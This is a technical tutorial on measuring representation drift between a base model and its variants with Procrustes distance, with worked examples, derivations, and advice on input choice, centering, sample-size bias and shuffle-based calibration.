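# Measuring representation drift and embedding robustness with Procrustes distance and subspace comparisons

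## What it means for a model's representations to drift

A neural network turns an input, such as a sentence or a photograph, into an output by passing it through a series of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, multiplies it by a table of learned numbers (the weights) and applies a simple nonlinear function to the result. The list that comes out of a chosen layer is the model's representation of the input, also called an embedding or an activation vector. Representation drift is the change in the vectors that the same layer produces for the same inputs between two versions of a model.

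Engineers care about drift because they build tools that depend on the vectors. A search service may store embeddings of millions of documents and compare each new query with them. A monitoring tool may rely on a probe, a simple and usually linear classifier trained to predict a property from the vectors, such as whether a request is harmful. When the model changes, the stored embeddings and the probe stay the same. Some changes in the vectors break these tools and others have no effect, but subtracting the old vectors from the new ones doesn't show which kind has occurred. Procrustes distance addresses part of this problem by rotating one set of vectors to match the other as closely as possible, then measuring the remaining difference. Subspace comparisons keep only the few directions along which the vectors vary most and measure how far those directions have turned.

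### The activation matrix

A single vector is hard to interpret, so researchers run n inputs through the model, take a vector of length d for each from the same layer, and stack the vectors as rows of an n by d table called the activation matrix. For example, a thousand sentences and a layer 4,096 numbers wide give a 1,000 by 4,096 matrix. The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) defines representations this way and requires that both matrices in a comparison come from the same inputs.

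Each row must represent the same input in both matrices. If row 17 represents a question about tax law in one matrix and a recipe in the other, the difference between the rows mixes a change of model with a change of subject, and no later calculation can separate the two. For example, *Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play* (2026) ran a fixed set of questions through a language model before and after further training and collected the vectors at every layer both times.

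In a small two-dimensional example, inputs A, B, C and D have the vectors (2, 2), (−2, −2), (−1, 1) and (1, −1), which form the rows of a matrix X. The singular value decomposition (SVD) finds the direction along which the rows extend furthest, then the perpendicular direction along which they extend furthest, and so on. Each direction has a singular value, which measures how far the rows extend along it. The decomposition is written X = U S Vᵀ, where the columns of V are the directions, the diagonal of S holds the singular values, and U contains each input's position along each direction, on a common scale. Here A and B lie on one diagonal of the plane, which has singular value 4, and C and D lie on the other, which has singular value 2.

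Two norms summarize the size of this matrix. The Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of the squared entries, here √20, or about 4.47. Using the singular values instead of the entries gives the same result, since 4² + 2² is also 20. The nuclear norm is the sum of the singular values, here 6. Unlike the Frobenius norm, it depends on how the variation spreads over directions. If all four inputs lay on one line and the Frobenius norm stayed at 4.47, the nuclear norm would fall to 4.47. The nuclear norm appears in the formula for Procrustes distance because the nuclear norm of the product of two activation matrices gives their overlap after the best rotation.

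### What changes between two runs

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on new data, usually much less than it was first trained on. Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) keeps the original weights fixed and learns corrections to selected weight matrices. Each correction is the product of two narrow matrices. For a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix and a correction of rank 8, LoRA trains 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million. This correction can change its own layer's output along only 8 directions, although later layers may spread the change across more.

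Quantization stores the weights at lower precision, for instance in 4 bits each instead of 16. Its simplest form involves no training, and the vectors move because rounding errors accumulate from layer to layer. Retraining from another random seed is a more drastic change. The architecture and data stay the same, but the starting weights are new, so training determines the role of every dimension in every layer from scratch.

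In all of these cases the inputs stay fixed and the model changes. The model before the change is the base model and the model after it is the variant. To test embedding robustness, researchers instead keep the model fixed and alter the inputs (with a typing error, a paraphrase, or noise in a picture) or perturb the vectors directly. If the model is robust, its vectors, or the results computed from them, change little. Drift and robustness are independent, so a variant's vectors may be far from its base model's even though it still gives a sentence and its misspelled copy similar vectors. Researchers sometimes track both at once. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) uses an artificial grammar in which different rules can produce interchangeable symbols. It compares a model's vectors for an input and for a rewritten input that should lead to the same next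 symbol, and repeats the comparison throughout fine-tuning. A fall in similarity indicates that the model has begun to distinguish two things it used to treat as synonyms.

A fine-tuned variant starts from its base model's weights, so each dimension of its vectors starts with the same role as in the base model. Many studies therefore compare the vectors directly, without rotating them first. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) measures the average cosine distance (one minus the cosine of the angle) between the vectors of the same held-out entities before and after training. This distance reached about 0.11, equivalent to an angle of about 27 degrees, under ordinary supervised fine-tuning. It settled near 0.05, or about 18 degrees, under self-distillation, a method that holds the model close to its own earlier outputs. How much a change of this size matters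 depends on how the vectors moved.

### What counts as no change

Every measure of drift depends on choosing which changes to ignore, and the small matrix above shows why that choice is not obvious. Suppose a variant rotates all four vectors by 90 degrees.

| Input | Base model | Variant |
|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 2) | (−2, 2) |
| B | (−2, −2) | (2, −2) |
| C | (−1, 1) | (−1, −1) |
| D | (1, −1) | (1, 1) |

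The distance from A to C is √10 in both columns, and all other distances and angles between inputs are also unchanged. But the Frobenius norm of the difference between the two matrices is 6.3, which is more than the norm of the base matrix.

On the base model, a probe that labels an input positive when its first number is above zero picks out A and D. With its weights frozen, the same probe picks out B and D on the variant and gets two of four labels wrong, which is no better than chance. A probe trained afresh on the variant would use the second number and recover A and D exactly. More generally, if Q is an orthogonal map (a rotation, possibly with a reflection) and w holds the weights of a linear classifier, then the rotated vectors XQ with the weights Qᵀw give the same scores as X with w. The new weights have the same length as the old ones, so the result holds even if training penalizes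 large weights. Retraining a linear classifier can therefore undo the effect of a rotation, though a classifier with frozen weights may fail badly.

The reader that adapts can be the rest of the network. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) includes a proof that one can rotate a language model's internal vectors, adjust the surrounding weights to match, and get identical outputs for every input. Between layers, many models only rescale each vector by its overall size, which a rotation doesn't change. The older LayerNorm step also subtracts the average of the coordinates, which singles out one direction. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that one therefore has to rewrite a model with LayerNorm in an equivalent form before rotating it.

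Engineers rotate models on purpose. *QuaRot* (2024) rotates a language model so that it loses less accuracy when its numbers are rounded to 4 bits. Subtracting the base model's vectors from the rotated model's would show large drift even before rounding, although the outputs had not changed. A probe trained on the base model's vectors would fail on the rotated model unless its weights were adjusted to match.

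The case for treating stretches, but not rotations, as real change seems strong for most purposes. A following layer can undo any invertible linear map, including one that stretches some directions and squeezes others, so some researchers have argued that a measure should ignore all such maps. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) gives two reasons against this. First, such a measure returns the same score for all full-rank representations once the layer has at least as many dimensions as there are inputs, so it is useless with 1,000 sentences and 4,096 dimensions. Second, the stretching carries information, because gradient descent, the standard training procedure, learns first along the directions of largest variation, and networks from different random starts develop similar directions of large variation.

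Ignoring rotations isn't always appropriate. Klabunde and colleagues give the example of word embeddings whose axes have fixed meanings, such as a scale from "dark" to "bright", where rotating the embeddings destroys those meanings. For cases where single neurons matter, *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* (Williams, Kornblith and colleagues, 2021) describes a stricter distance that ignores only the order of the neurons, because their numbering is arbitrary.

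A shift of the whole cloud of vectors raises the same question and is easy to overlook. Like a rotation, it can make a frozen probe fail. *Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) measures drift as the distance between the base model's average vector and the variant's average vector on the same prompts. Williams and colleagues, like most users of Procrustes distance, first subtract each model's average, which makes both averages zero and removes the drift that the fine-tuning study measured. The two methods therefore measure separate parts of the change, and one can give a large value while the other gives zero.

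### Rotation without loss of performance

*Shared Representational Geometry Across Neural Networks* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2018) examines how much of the difference between real networks is rotation. The study trained 40 image classifiers, using ten random starts for each combination of two architectures and two picture sets. It fitted orthogonal maps from each network to a common space on some images and tested the maps on others. In the last hidden layer of the simpler architecture, the maps accounted for 91% of the variance on one picture set and 89% on the other. The figure was lower in earlier layers and in ResNet18, the larger architecture, so separately trained networks are only roughly rotations of one another. These were also small models by present standards. Still, if no rotation is fitted, comparing a retrained variant with the original mostly measures the effect of the random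 starting weights.

Rotation can also happen within a single network that already performs its task. *Contribution of task-irrelevant stimuli to drift of neural representations* (Pashakhanloo, 2025) kept training small networks long after their performance had levelled off. One network had to capture the 30 directions of largest variation in 50-dimensional inputs. Its learning rule determines which 30-dimensional subspace the outputs must represent but not the orientation within it, so any rotation of a solution is also a solution. During continued training, the network kept the correct subspace and its output vectors kept their lengths, but the vector for a given input turned steadily away from its earlier position.

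The drift came from the part of the data that the network had learned to ignore. At a solution, the update from each example is proportional to the product of the example's relevant and irrelevant components, so it is zero when either is missing. Real examples contain both, and their small updates add up to a random walk among equally good solutions. For this network, the drift rate is approximately η³λ²(m − 1)(n − m)/8, where η is the learning rate, λ is the (small) variance of the irrelevant input, and n and m are the numbers of input and output dimensions. Doubling the learning rate therefore makes the drift eight times as fast.

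A second experiment used a nonlinear network with ten hidden units that had to report a position on a ring. Over time, the units changed which positions they responded to, but the inner products between the vectors for different positions stayed stable. Lu and colleagues prove that two sets of vectors have identical inner products exactly when both can be produced by applying orthogonal maps to one shared set, so the stable inner products indicate a rotation.

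Pashakhanloo uses the word drift only for changes that occur after performance has settled, which is narrower than the sense that covers fine-tuning. The derivations hold for linear networks and the simulations are small, so how fast drift happens in a large language model is an open question. The experiments do establish that a stable task score is not evidence that the vectors are stable. Klabunde and colleagues state more generally that if two models' outputs differ, their representations must differ at some layer, unless the final layer explains the whole difference, but models with the same outputs may have quite different representations.

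### Where the methods come from

Procrustes was a bandit in Greek myth who stretched his victims or cut off their limbs to make them fit his bed. Psychologists gave his name to the problem of matching one table of factors to another, which often arises in factor analysis, a method that explains many test scores by a few underlying factors. According to Crosilla's *Procrustes Analysis and Geodetic Sciences*, Peter Schönemann solved the problem for a pure orthogonal map in 1966, and he and Carroll added a shift and a change of scale in 1970. Gower's *Generalized procrustes analysis* (1975) extended the fit to any number of configurations at once. Statisticians who study shape then adopted the method, since two bones have the same shape if moving, turning and resizing one makes its landmarks coincide with those of the other. *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*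 (2024) mentions anatomy and handwriting among the method's uses.

Linguists encountered the same problem with word embeddings. In *Diachronic Word Embeddings Reveal Statistical Laws of Semantic Change*, Hamilton, Leskovec and Jurafsky (2016) trained separate embeddings on the text of each decade, over two centuries and four languages. Each training run leaves the vectors in an arbitrary orientation, so they rotated each decade onto the next and then measured how far each word had moved. *Statistically Significant Detection of Linguistic Change* (2014) had already set out an assumption that such alignment needs, which is that most words keep their meaning. The same caution applies to models, because the fitted rotation follows the majority of inputs and will absorb some of the change if most of them have changed. *Simple, Interpretable and Stable Method for Detecting Words with Usage Change*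 (2021) describes the method of Hamilton and colleagues as still the predominant one. A recent study of Sinhala, *Dynamics of Meaning* (2026), reports both the size of the rotation and the mismatch that remains after it, which is sensible wherever a frozen classifier depends on the vectors.

Researchers have compared neural networks since at least 2000, for most of that time using correlations between neurons or between tables of similarities. Williams and colleagues applied the mathematics of shape to the problem in 2021. Their main reason was that several popular similarity scores violate the triangle inequality, which Procrustes distance satisfies. Under a score that violates it, two networks can both be rated close to a third and yet far from each other.

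## Collecting two comparable sets of activations

An activation matrix depends on the model and on the engineer's choices: which inputs to run, which layer to read, which token's vector to keep, whether to wrap the inputs in a chat template, and how to center and scale the result. Each choice removes something from the comparison. This is often harmless, but sometimes it removes the drift the engineer wanted to find.

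### Inputs and layer

The measured distance between two models depends on the inputs used. *Estimating Shape Distances on Neural Representations with Limited Samples* (Pospisil, Larsen and colleagues, 2023) defines Procrustes distance as an average over a distribution of inputs. If a team fine-tunes a model on medical notes but measures drift on encyclopedia articles, the distance may be small even though the vectors for medical text have moved a long way. If the team measures only on medical notes, the distance may be large even though the vectors have barely moved for the encyclopedia articles that its search service mostly handles. It is safer to collect one set of inputs that resembles the fine-tuning data and another that resembles the inputs expected in use, and to compute a separate distance for each.

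Both models should read the same fixed text. If the vectors come from continuations that each model generates itself, the rows of the two activation matrices no longer correspond.

Each layer gives its own activation matrix, and the natural choice is the layer that the probe or search index uses. The comparison then misses any changes in later layers. If fine-tuning changed only layers 20 and above, the vectors at layer 15 are identical in both models, so the drift there is zero even if the outputs changed a lot. Whether the vectors are taken before or after a normalization step also matters, because normalization discards most of the information about their length.

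When nobody knows which layer matters, comparing every layer of one model with every layer of the other and reporting only the best match can overstate their similarity. Two 32-layer models give 1,024 pairs, and the largest of 1,024 noisy scores is high by chance. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, simulated this with models whose layers held unrelated random vectors. They used CKA (centered kernel alignment), a similarity score that compares the two matrices of inner products between inputs. The best score rose as they increased the number of layers from 2 to 128, even though the vectors were unrelated. A base model and its fine-tuned variant have the same layers in the same order, so one can compare each layer with its counterpart and plot the scores for all layers.

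### Tokens and templates

A language model computes a vector for every token (a word or part of a word), so we need a rule for combining or selecting an input's vectors to get one row. Mean pooling averages them, which dilutes changes at single positions. If only the last of 100 vectors moves, the average moves by a hundredth as much. In many language models, the first token's vector is also far larger in magnitude than the others and can dominate the average. Keeping only the last token's vector preserves a change there but misses changes elsewhere. Each row then also depends on how the input happens to end, and if the software pads short inputs at the end, the last position holds filler.

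A third option is to keep every token as its own row. This multiplies n, but tokens from one document resemble each other, so 100,000 tokens from 200 documents provide far less information than 100,000 independent inputs. If a tool already depends on the vectors, the tool's pooling rule is the right one for the comparison.

A chat template is the fixed text, including special markers, that chat software puts around a user's words to show who is speaking. These markers are rare in the training data of a plain-text model but appear in almost every example used to fine-tune its chat variant. Leaving the template out of both runs therefore hides any drift that appears only in conversation, which may be the only way people use the variant. Using it in both runs includes that drift, but using it for the variant alone is a mistake because the two matrices then come from different inputs. Some templates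 also insert the current date, so inputs can differ by accident between runs on different days. Building each token sequence once and feeding it to both models avoids this.

### Centering and scaling

Centering subtracts each model's average vector from its activations, which removes any shift they all share. Without centering, if the average vector accounts for 90% of the squared Frobenius norm in both models, a rotation can line up the two averages, and Procrustes similarity will be at least 0.9 even when the remaining 10% is unrelated. So it usually makes sense to center each matrix by its own average, and to record the distance between the two averages before discarding them.

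Dividing each matrix by its Frobenius norm removes overall size. Klabunde and colleagues point out that uniform scaling preserves the angles between vectors and multiplies every distance by the same factor. If fine-tuning only doubles the length of every vector, the matrices are identical after scaling. But a frozen probe with a fixed offset may give different answers on the unscaled activations, because the offset is now half as large relative to the rest of the score. The ratio of the two norms is therefore also worth recording before scaling.

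Scaling each row to unit length also removes differences in length between inputs. In the four-point example from the previous section, where the singular values were 4 and 2, row scaling puts all four points at distance 1 from the origin and makes both singular values √2. If a variant had shrunk C and D to a tenth of their length, row scaling would hide the change completely. This doesn't matter for a search service that compares documents by cosine, since cosine ignores length.

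The order of the steps also matters. *How much does the map of science depend on the embedding model?* (2026), which compares embeddings of scientific articles, scales the rows before centering the columns and notes that the result then depends on where the original cloud lay. For example, if we add (10, 0) to the four points, they all lie in nearly the same direction from the origin, so scaling their rows squeezes the square into something close to a line. Centering first would have removed the shift exactly.

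### Why the number of inputs matters

Even with perfect preprocessing, too few inputs make two models look more alike than they are. Procrustes distance uses the rotation that best fits the sample, and a rotation in many dimensions is flexible enough that it can fit chance patterns in a small sample. For example, an orthogonal map in 4,096 dimensions has about 8.4 million free parameters, while 50 inputs provide only 204,800 numbers per model.

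The average squared distance per input computed on a sample is too small in expectation, because the best rotation for the sample fits that sample at least as well as the population's best rotation does. Its expected value rises toward the true value as n grows. Lu and colleagues fitted maps on some images and tested them on others. That design tends to overestimate the distance, because a rotation fitted to one sample cannot fit fresh inputs better on average than the population's best rotation. Computing both estimates gives a rough bracket around the true distance.

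Pospisil and colleagues proved that, for vectors of bounded size, the ordinary estimate's error in the squared distance, divided by d, is at most roughly proportional to d/√n, ignoring logarithmic factors. Halving this guaranteed error takes four times as many inputs, and so does keeping it constant when d doubles. They also constructed a pair of networks for which the error is proportional to √(d/n), so the dependence on n can't be improved in general. The dependence on d is less settled, and doubling d may require anywhere from two to four times as many inputs. These are worst-case results, and the two networks in the constructed pair have nothing in common.

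### The score of two unrelated matrices

The same worst case, two matrices of pure noise, gives a useful reference value because we can calculate its Procrustes similarity. Let X and Y be n by d matrices of independent standard normal numbers. Their Procrustes similarity is the nuclear norm of XᵀY divided by the product of the Frobenius norms of X and Y. Each Frobenius norm is close to √(nd), so the denominator is close to nd whatever the shape of the matrices, and only the numerator remains to be calculated.

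Take n much larger than d. Each entry of XᵀY is a sum of n products of independent numbers, so it has mean 0 and variance n, and the whole d by d matrix behaves like √n times a matrix of standard normal numbers. The singular values of such a matrix follow the quarter-circle law, a standard result in random matrix theory. They lie between 0 and 2√(nd), their histogram has the shape of a quarter circle, and their average is 8/(3π), or about 0.85, times √(nd). There are d of them, so the nuclear norm is about 0.85 d√(nd). Dividing by nd gives

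similarity of unrelated matrices ≈ 0.85 √(d/n).

With n = 76,800 and d = 768, √(d/n) is 0.1, so two unrelated matrices score about 8/(3π) × 0.1 ≈ 0.085. Pospisil and colleagues derived the constant 8/(3π) for coordinates that are randomly +1 or −1, and their simulations with normally distributed coordinates matched it closely.

When n is much smaller than d, the rows of X are nearly the corners of a regular simplex, the higher-dimensional version of an equilateral triangle. Each row has squared length close to d, and the inner product of two different rows is only about √d in size. For d = 4,096, the cosine between two rows is typically around 1/64, so they are within about one degree of perpendicular. All n points therefore lie at nearly the same distance from the origin and from one another. The rows of Y form a simplex of the same size. An orthogonal map can carry any regular simplex onto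 any other of equal size, with the corners in any order, so the similarity is close to 1 even though row 17 of X has nothing to do with row 17 of Y.

The similarity falls short of 1 by n/(4d) because the inner products are not exactly zero. With n = 50 and d = 4,096, two matrices of noise have a similarity of 1 − 50/16,384, or 0.997. In the limit of large matrices, this formula holds up to n = d, where the similarity is 0.75. When n exceeds d, the similarity falls further and soon approaches 0.85√(d/n).

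| Number of inputs | Unrelated matrices, d = 768 | Unrelated matrices, d = 4,096 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.98 | 0.997 |
| 1,000 | 0.68 | 0.94 |
| 10,000 | 0.23 | 0.52 |
| 76,800 | 0.085 | 0.19 |
| 409,600 | 0.037 | 0.085 |

Physicists call the same quantity root fidelity and use it to compare quantum states. In *Random density matrices*, Laha, Aggarwal and Kumar (2021) calculated its exact average for random matrices of finite size, though with complex rather than real entries.

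With the thousand sentences and 4,096 dimensions of the previous section, noise would thus score 0.94, so a score of 0.95 would be very weak evidence that two models resemble each other. The inflation also affects models that do share something. Gröger and colleagues prove that if two representations share a fixed part of their variance and n is fixed, the measured CKA goes to 1 as the dimension grows, whatever the true value, because both matrices of inner products approach a multiple of the identity. The same argument applies to Procrustes similarity, which is 1 whenever the inner products match. If something new has replaced half the variance in a wide layer, a comparison on 50 inputs may barely show it.

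Comparing the two sets of activations without rotating either one involves no fitted map, so there is nothing to overfit. For unrelated noise, the similarity is zero on average, with a typical deviation of 1/√(nd), or about 0.002 for n = 50 inputs and d = 4,096 dimensions. When there are few inputs, this is safer than a rotated comparison for a fine-tuned or quantized variant, but not for a model retrained from another seed.

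### Correlated dimensions

The dimensions of real activations are correlated, so most of the variance lies in fewer than d directions. If the variance is spread evenly over k directions, the formulas above hold with k in place of d. With k = 100, unrelated matrices from a 4,096-dimensional layer would score 0.875 at n = 50, instead of 0.997, and 0.085 at n = 10,000.

Real variance is also uneven, and the usual summary is the participation ratio. If λ₁, …, λ_d are the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix (the variances along the principal directions), it equals

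(λ₁ + … + λ_d)² / (λ₁² + … + λ_d²).

The participation ratio equals d when all the variances are equal and 1 when one direction has all the variance. In the four-point example, the variances are in the ratio 16 to 4, so the participation ratio is 400/272, or about 1.5.

Substituting the participation ratio for d in the formula can give badly wrong results. Suppose one direction carries half the variance and another thousand directions share the rest equally. The participation ratio is about 4. But when n is large, two unrelated matrices of this kind are about as similar as two unrelated matrices with 250 to 300 equal directions, because a nuclear norm adds up many small singular values that hardly affect a sum of squares.

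Evidence from trained networks also counts against the simple rule that a higher effective dimension, as measured by the participation ratio, always means more inflation. Pospisil and colleagues took the layer before the output in two versions of ResNet-50, an image classifier, and drew 100 units from each, 1,000 times. They compared estimates from 50 images with a reference value from 432,064 images. The error fell as the participation ratio rose, with a correlation of −0.31, though the true similarity also varied between draws, which may be part of the reason. Either way, two models with different participation ratios can show different amounts of inflation at the same n, and it's better to measure the reference value on the actual data than to calculate it.

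### Corrected estimates

Pospisil and colleagues also proposed an estimator with less bias. The hard part of the distance to estimate is the nuclear norm of the true cross-covariance matrix, which is the sum of the square roots of the eigenvalues of that matrix times its transpose. Sums of whole powers of these eigenvalues can be estimated without bias by multiplying terms from different inputs, but the sum of their square roots can't. The method therefore approximates the square root with a polynomial and picks coefficients that balance bias against variance, under a limit on bias that the user sets. A tight limit requires higher powers, which make the estimate noisy.

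On recordings of 40 neurons in the visual cortex of mice responding to 400 images, the new estimator correctly gave a similarity near 0 for unrelated responses, while the ordinary formula gave too high a value. For repeated recordings of the same neurons, where the true similarity was 1, the new estimator did worse than the ordinary formula, and its confidence interval covered almost the whole range. Comparing a model with a lightly fine-tuned version of it is much more like comparing repeated recordings than unrelated responses. For measuring drift, it therefore seems better to use the ordinary formula with more inputs than to use the new estimator, at least where inputs are easy to collect.

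The bias can't be removed completely, because neither squared Procrustes distance nor CKA has an unbiased estimator, as Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2026) prove in *Centered Kernel Distance*. They study a distance that does have one, which compares the two models' centered inner products. The ordinary estimate of this distance is inflated because it includes pairs that match an input or a neuron with itself, and the corrected estimate leaves those pairs out. The correction for neurons builds on Chun and colleagues (2025). It matters mostly in brain recordings, which capture a small sample of the cells, whereas an engineer can usually read all d dimensions of a layer. Xiong and colleagues don't claim that their distance is better in general. They also warn that resampling the data gives unreliable error estimates when the distance is near zero, as it is when drift is small.

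A simpler approach keeps the score and measures its inflation. Gröger and colleagues shuffle the rows of one matrix, so that each input in X is paired with a random input in Y, and recompute the score. The shuffle preserves the dimension, the correlations within each matrix and the number of inputs, and breaks only the pairing. After K shuffles, the p-value is (1 + m)/(K + 1), where m is the number of shuffled scores at least as high as the real one. They also define a calibrated score, (s − τ)/(1 − τ), where s is the real score and τ is a threshold that about 5% of shuffled scores exceed. The calibrated score is set to zero when s is below τ.

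Calibration can overturn a conclusion. Earlier research reported that image and language models grow more alike as they become more capable. Gröger and colleagues repeated the comparison on 204 pairs of models with 1,024 inputs. The dimension ranged from about a fifth of the number of inputs to eight times that number. After calibration, the correlation between a Procrustes score and the language model's capability fell from 0.89 to 0.39. Much of the apparent trend arose because larger models have more layers, and wider ones.

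Xiong and colleagues object that finding a zero point by resampling doesn't correct the biased estimate underneath, and this objection matters for drift. Shuffling tests whether two models are related at all, and a base model and its fine-tuned copy always are. Here, shuffling is useful for showing how much of the scale is left. If shuffled pairs score 0.997, all possible amounts of drift must fit between 0.997 and 1. A change of 0.001 in the raw score then moves the calibrated score by a third of its range, and rescaling can't make such a measurement precise.

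### A procedure

1. Build the token sequences once and run both models on them. Record the distance between the two average vectors and the ratio of the norms, then center each matrix and scale it to unit Frobenius norm.
2. Compute the distance on random subsets of increasing size, for example 1,000, 2,000, 4,000 and so on up to the full set, repeating the center-and-scale step each time. Plot it against n. If the curve has flattened, the last value is usable. If it is still climbing, treat the last value as a lower bound and collect more inputs. Memory is rarely an obstacle, because XᵀY is only d by d and one can add it up in batches.
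3. At each n, shuffle the rows of one matrix and recompute the distance, about 200 times. Plot these values on the same axes. If the inputs come in groups, such as many passages from each document, shuffle in a way that respects the groups, for instance by exchanging whole documents of equal length. When the shuffled distances are themselves close to zero, n is too small for a Procrustes comparison.
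4. Report n, d, the layer, the pooling rule, the template, the order of centering and scaling, and the participation ratio of each matrix alongside the distance and its shuffled value.

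## Computing Procrustes distance

Let X and Y be the centered activation matrices of the base model and the variant, with the same n inputs in the same rows. Procrustes distance is the smallest value of ‖X − YQ‖ over all orthogonal maps Q, where ‖·‖ is the Frobenius norm. One singular value decomposition gives the best Q exactly, without a search.

Four inputs are enough to show every step. The base model places them at the corners of a square. The variant stretches the square by a factor of 2 along the first axis and then rotates it by 90 degrees.

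| Input | Base model, X | After the stretch | Variant, Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | (2, 0) | (0, 2) |
| B | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) |
| C | (−1, 0) | (−2, 0) | (0, −2) |
| D | (0, −1) | (0, −1) | (1, 0) |

Both matrices already have an average of zero. Without rotation, the squared distances between them for the four inputs are 5, 2, 5 and 2, which add up to 14.

### Deriving the formula

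Expanding the square gives

‖X − YQ‖² = ‖X‖² + ‖YQ‖² − 2 tr(XᵀYQ),

where tr, the trace, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. An orthogonal map leaves lengths unchanged, so ‖YQ‖ = ‖Y‖, and Q affects only the last term. The best map is therefore the one that makes tr(XᵀYQ) as large as possible.

Now take the singular value decomposition XᵀY = U S Vᵀ. Moving the first factor of a product to the end doesn't change the trace, so

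tr(U S VᵀQ) = tr(S VᵀQU) = s₁Z₁₁ + s₂Z₂₂ + … + s_d Z_dd,

where s₁, …, s_d are the singular values and Z = VᵀQU. As a product of orthogonal matrices, Z is itself orthogonal. Its columns have length 1, so none of its entries can exceed 1. Since the singular values are never negative, the sum is largest when every diagonal entry of Z equals 1, which makes Z the identity matrix. Solving VᵀQU = I gives the best map, Q = VUᵀ, and the trace becomes the sum of the singular values, the nuclear norm ‖XᵀY‖∗. The squared Procrustes distance is therefore

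‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2‖XᵀY‖∗.

For the square, ‖X‖² = 4 and ‖Y‖² = 10. The product XᵀY has rows (0, 4) and (−2, 0), and its singular values are 4 and 2, which sum to 6. The squared distance is 4 + 10 − 2 × 6 = 2. The best map Q has rows (0, −1) and (1, 0), and multiplying Y by it turns the variant back by 90 degrees, onto the stretched points in the table's third column. This rotation reduces the squared distance from 14 to 2, leaving a gap of 1 at A and another of 1 at C.

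The formula allows reflections as well as rotations. Classical shape analysis usually forbids reflections, because a left hand and a right hand are different shapes. Allowing them makes more sense for networks. Harvey, Larsen and Williams (2023), in *Duality of Bures and Shape Distances with Implications for Comparing Neural Representations*, point out that neurons are numbered arbitrarily and that renumbering them can require a reflection. Swapping two neurons, for example, is a reflection. If the variant had also mirrored the square, a fit limited to rotations would have to subtract the smallest singular value instead of adding it, and the squared distance would be 4 + 10 − 2(4 − 2) = 10.

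Computing the product takes time proportional to nd², and the decomposition takes time proportional to d³, which is manageable for a layer with 4,096 dimensions. When drift is small, the formula subtracts two nearly equal numbers, and 32-bit arithmetic keeps only about seven significant digits. For matrices of unit norm, a distance below about 0.001 may therefore be mostly rounding error. In that range, it is better to use 64-bit arithmetic or to compute Q and measure X − YQ directly.

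### One name for several quantities

Researchers use the name Procrustes distance for several quantities, which can differ greatly for the same pair of models. Harvey and colleagues (2023) center the matrices but do not rescale them, so a variant that doubles every vector is far from its base model. Khosla and Williams (2023), in *Soft Matching Distance*, also scale both matrices to unit Frobenius norm, which puts the same variant at distance zero. Klabunde and colleagues define the distance without centering or scaling, and mention that other researchers report its square.

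Most of these quantities are functions of the Procrustes similarity, s = ‖XᵀY‖∗ / (‖X‖‖Y‖), which is 6/√40, or 0.949, for the square.

| Quantity | Formula | Value for the square | True metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared Procrustes distance | ‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2‖XᵀY‖∗ | 2 | no |
| Procrustes distance | square root of the above | 1.414 | yes |
| Squared distance at unit norm | 2(1 − s) | 0.103 | no |
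| Distance at unit norm | √(2(1 − s)) | 0.320 | yes |
| Angular distance | arccos s | 18.4° (0.322 radians) | yes |
| Squared distance at unit norm, with a fitted scale factor | 1 − s² | 0.100 | no |

Shape theorists call the angular distance the Riemannian shape distance. Matrices of unit norm lie on a sphere. The angle is the length of the shortest path between two of them along the surface, and the distance at unit norm is the length of the straight line between them through the inside. The two are almost equal for small drift, but for completely unrelated matrices the angle is 1.571 radians (90 degrees) and the straight line is 1.414. The procrustes function in the Python library SciPy returns the quantity in the last row of the table, and it fits a scale factor along with the map.

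The name "Procrustes similarity" is no more settled. *Geometric Stability* (2026) defines it as one minus the squared residual divided by the sum of the two squared norms. It first scales both matrices to unit norm, which makes the sum 2 and the result s. Without the scaling, the same formula would give 1 − 2/14, or 0.857, for the square. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) compares a model's weights instead of its activations. It converts the unsquared distance into a similarity, using the sum of the squared norms as an upper bound on the squared residual. A similarity built from an unsquared distance can be far lower. For the square, 1 − √(2/14) is 0.62. Readers therefore need the formula before they can compare a reported "Procrustes similarity" of 0.86 with other values.

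Another score, the aligned cosine, is the mean cosine between each row of X and the matching row of YQ after Q is fitted. Klabunde and colleagues trace it to work on changes in word meaning. It is exactly 1 for the square because the stretch changed the lengths of A and C but not their directions. It suits a search service that ranks by cosine but is a poor choice for anything sensitive to vector length.

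The closed form also works when the two layers have different widths, as when a small model learns to imitate a large one. The matrices can't be subtracted in that case, but XᵀY still has singular values. Harvey and colleagues note that adding columns of zeros to the narrower matrix and fitting a map as usual gives the same result. Suppose a variant has one dimension and gives A, B, C and D the values 1, 0, −1 and 0. Its squared norm is 2 and the nuclear norm of the cross-product is also 2, so its squared distance from X is 4 + 2 − 2 × 2 = 2. Its similarity to X is 0.707, which corresponds to an angle of 45 degrees.

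One can also restrict the maps to reorderings of the neurons. The squared distance for the square is then 10, compared with 2 for the full fit and 14 for the unrotated comparison. Swapping the variant's two neurons matches A and C in direction, but no reordering can reverse the sign of the other neuron. Khosla and Williams extend this stricter distance to layers of unequal width by letting one neuron match fractions of several others. They used it to show that individual neurons in the deep layers of separately trained networks match better than chance, which a distance that ignores rotation can't detect.

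Convolutional layers compute a vector at every position in an image. Williams and colleagues advise treating each position as its own row, because flattening the whole image into one long row would let the map mix positions, and scrambled pictures could then count as equivalent to intact ones.

### True metrics

A distance is a metric if it is zero only between equivalent objects, is the same in both directions, and obeys the triangle inequality, meaning the distance from X to Y is never greater than the distance from X to W plus the distance from W to Y. Williams and colleagues prove that the unsquared Procrustes distance and the angle are both metrics when all rotated copies of a matrix are counted as equivalent.

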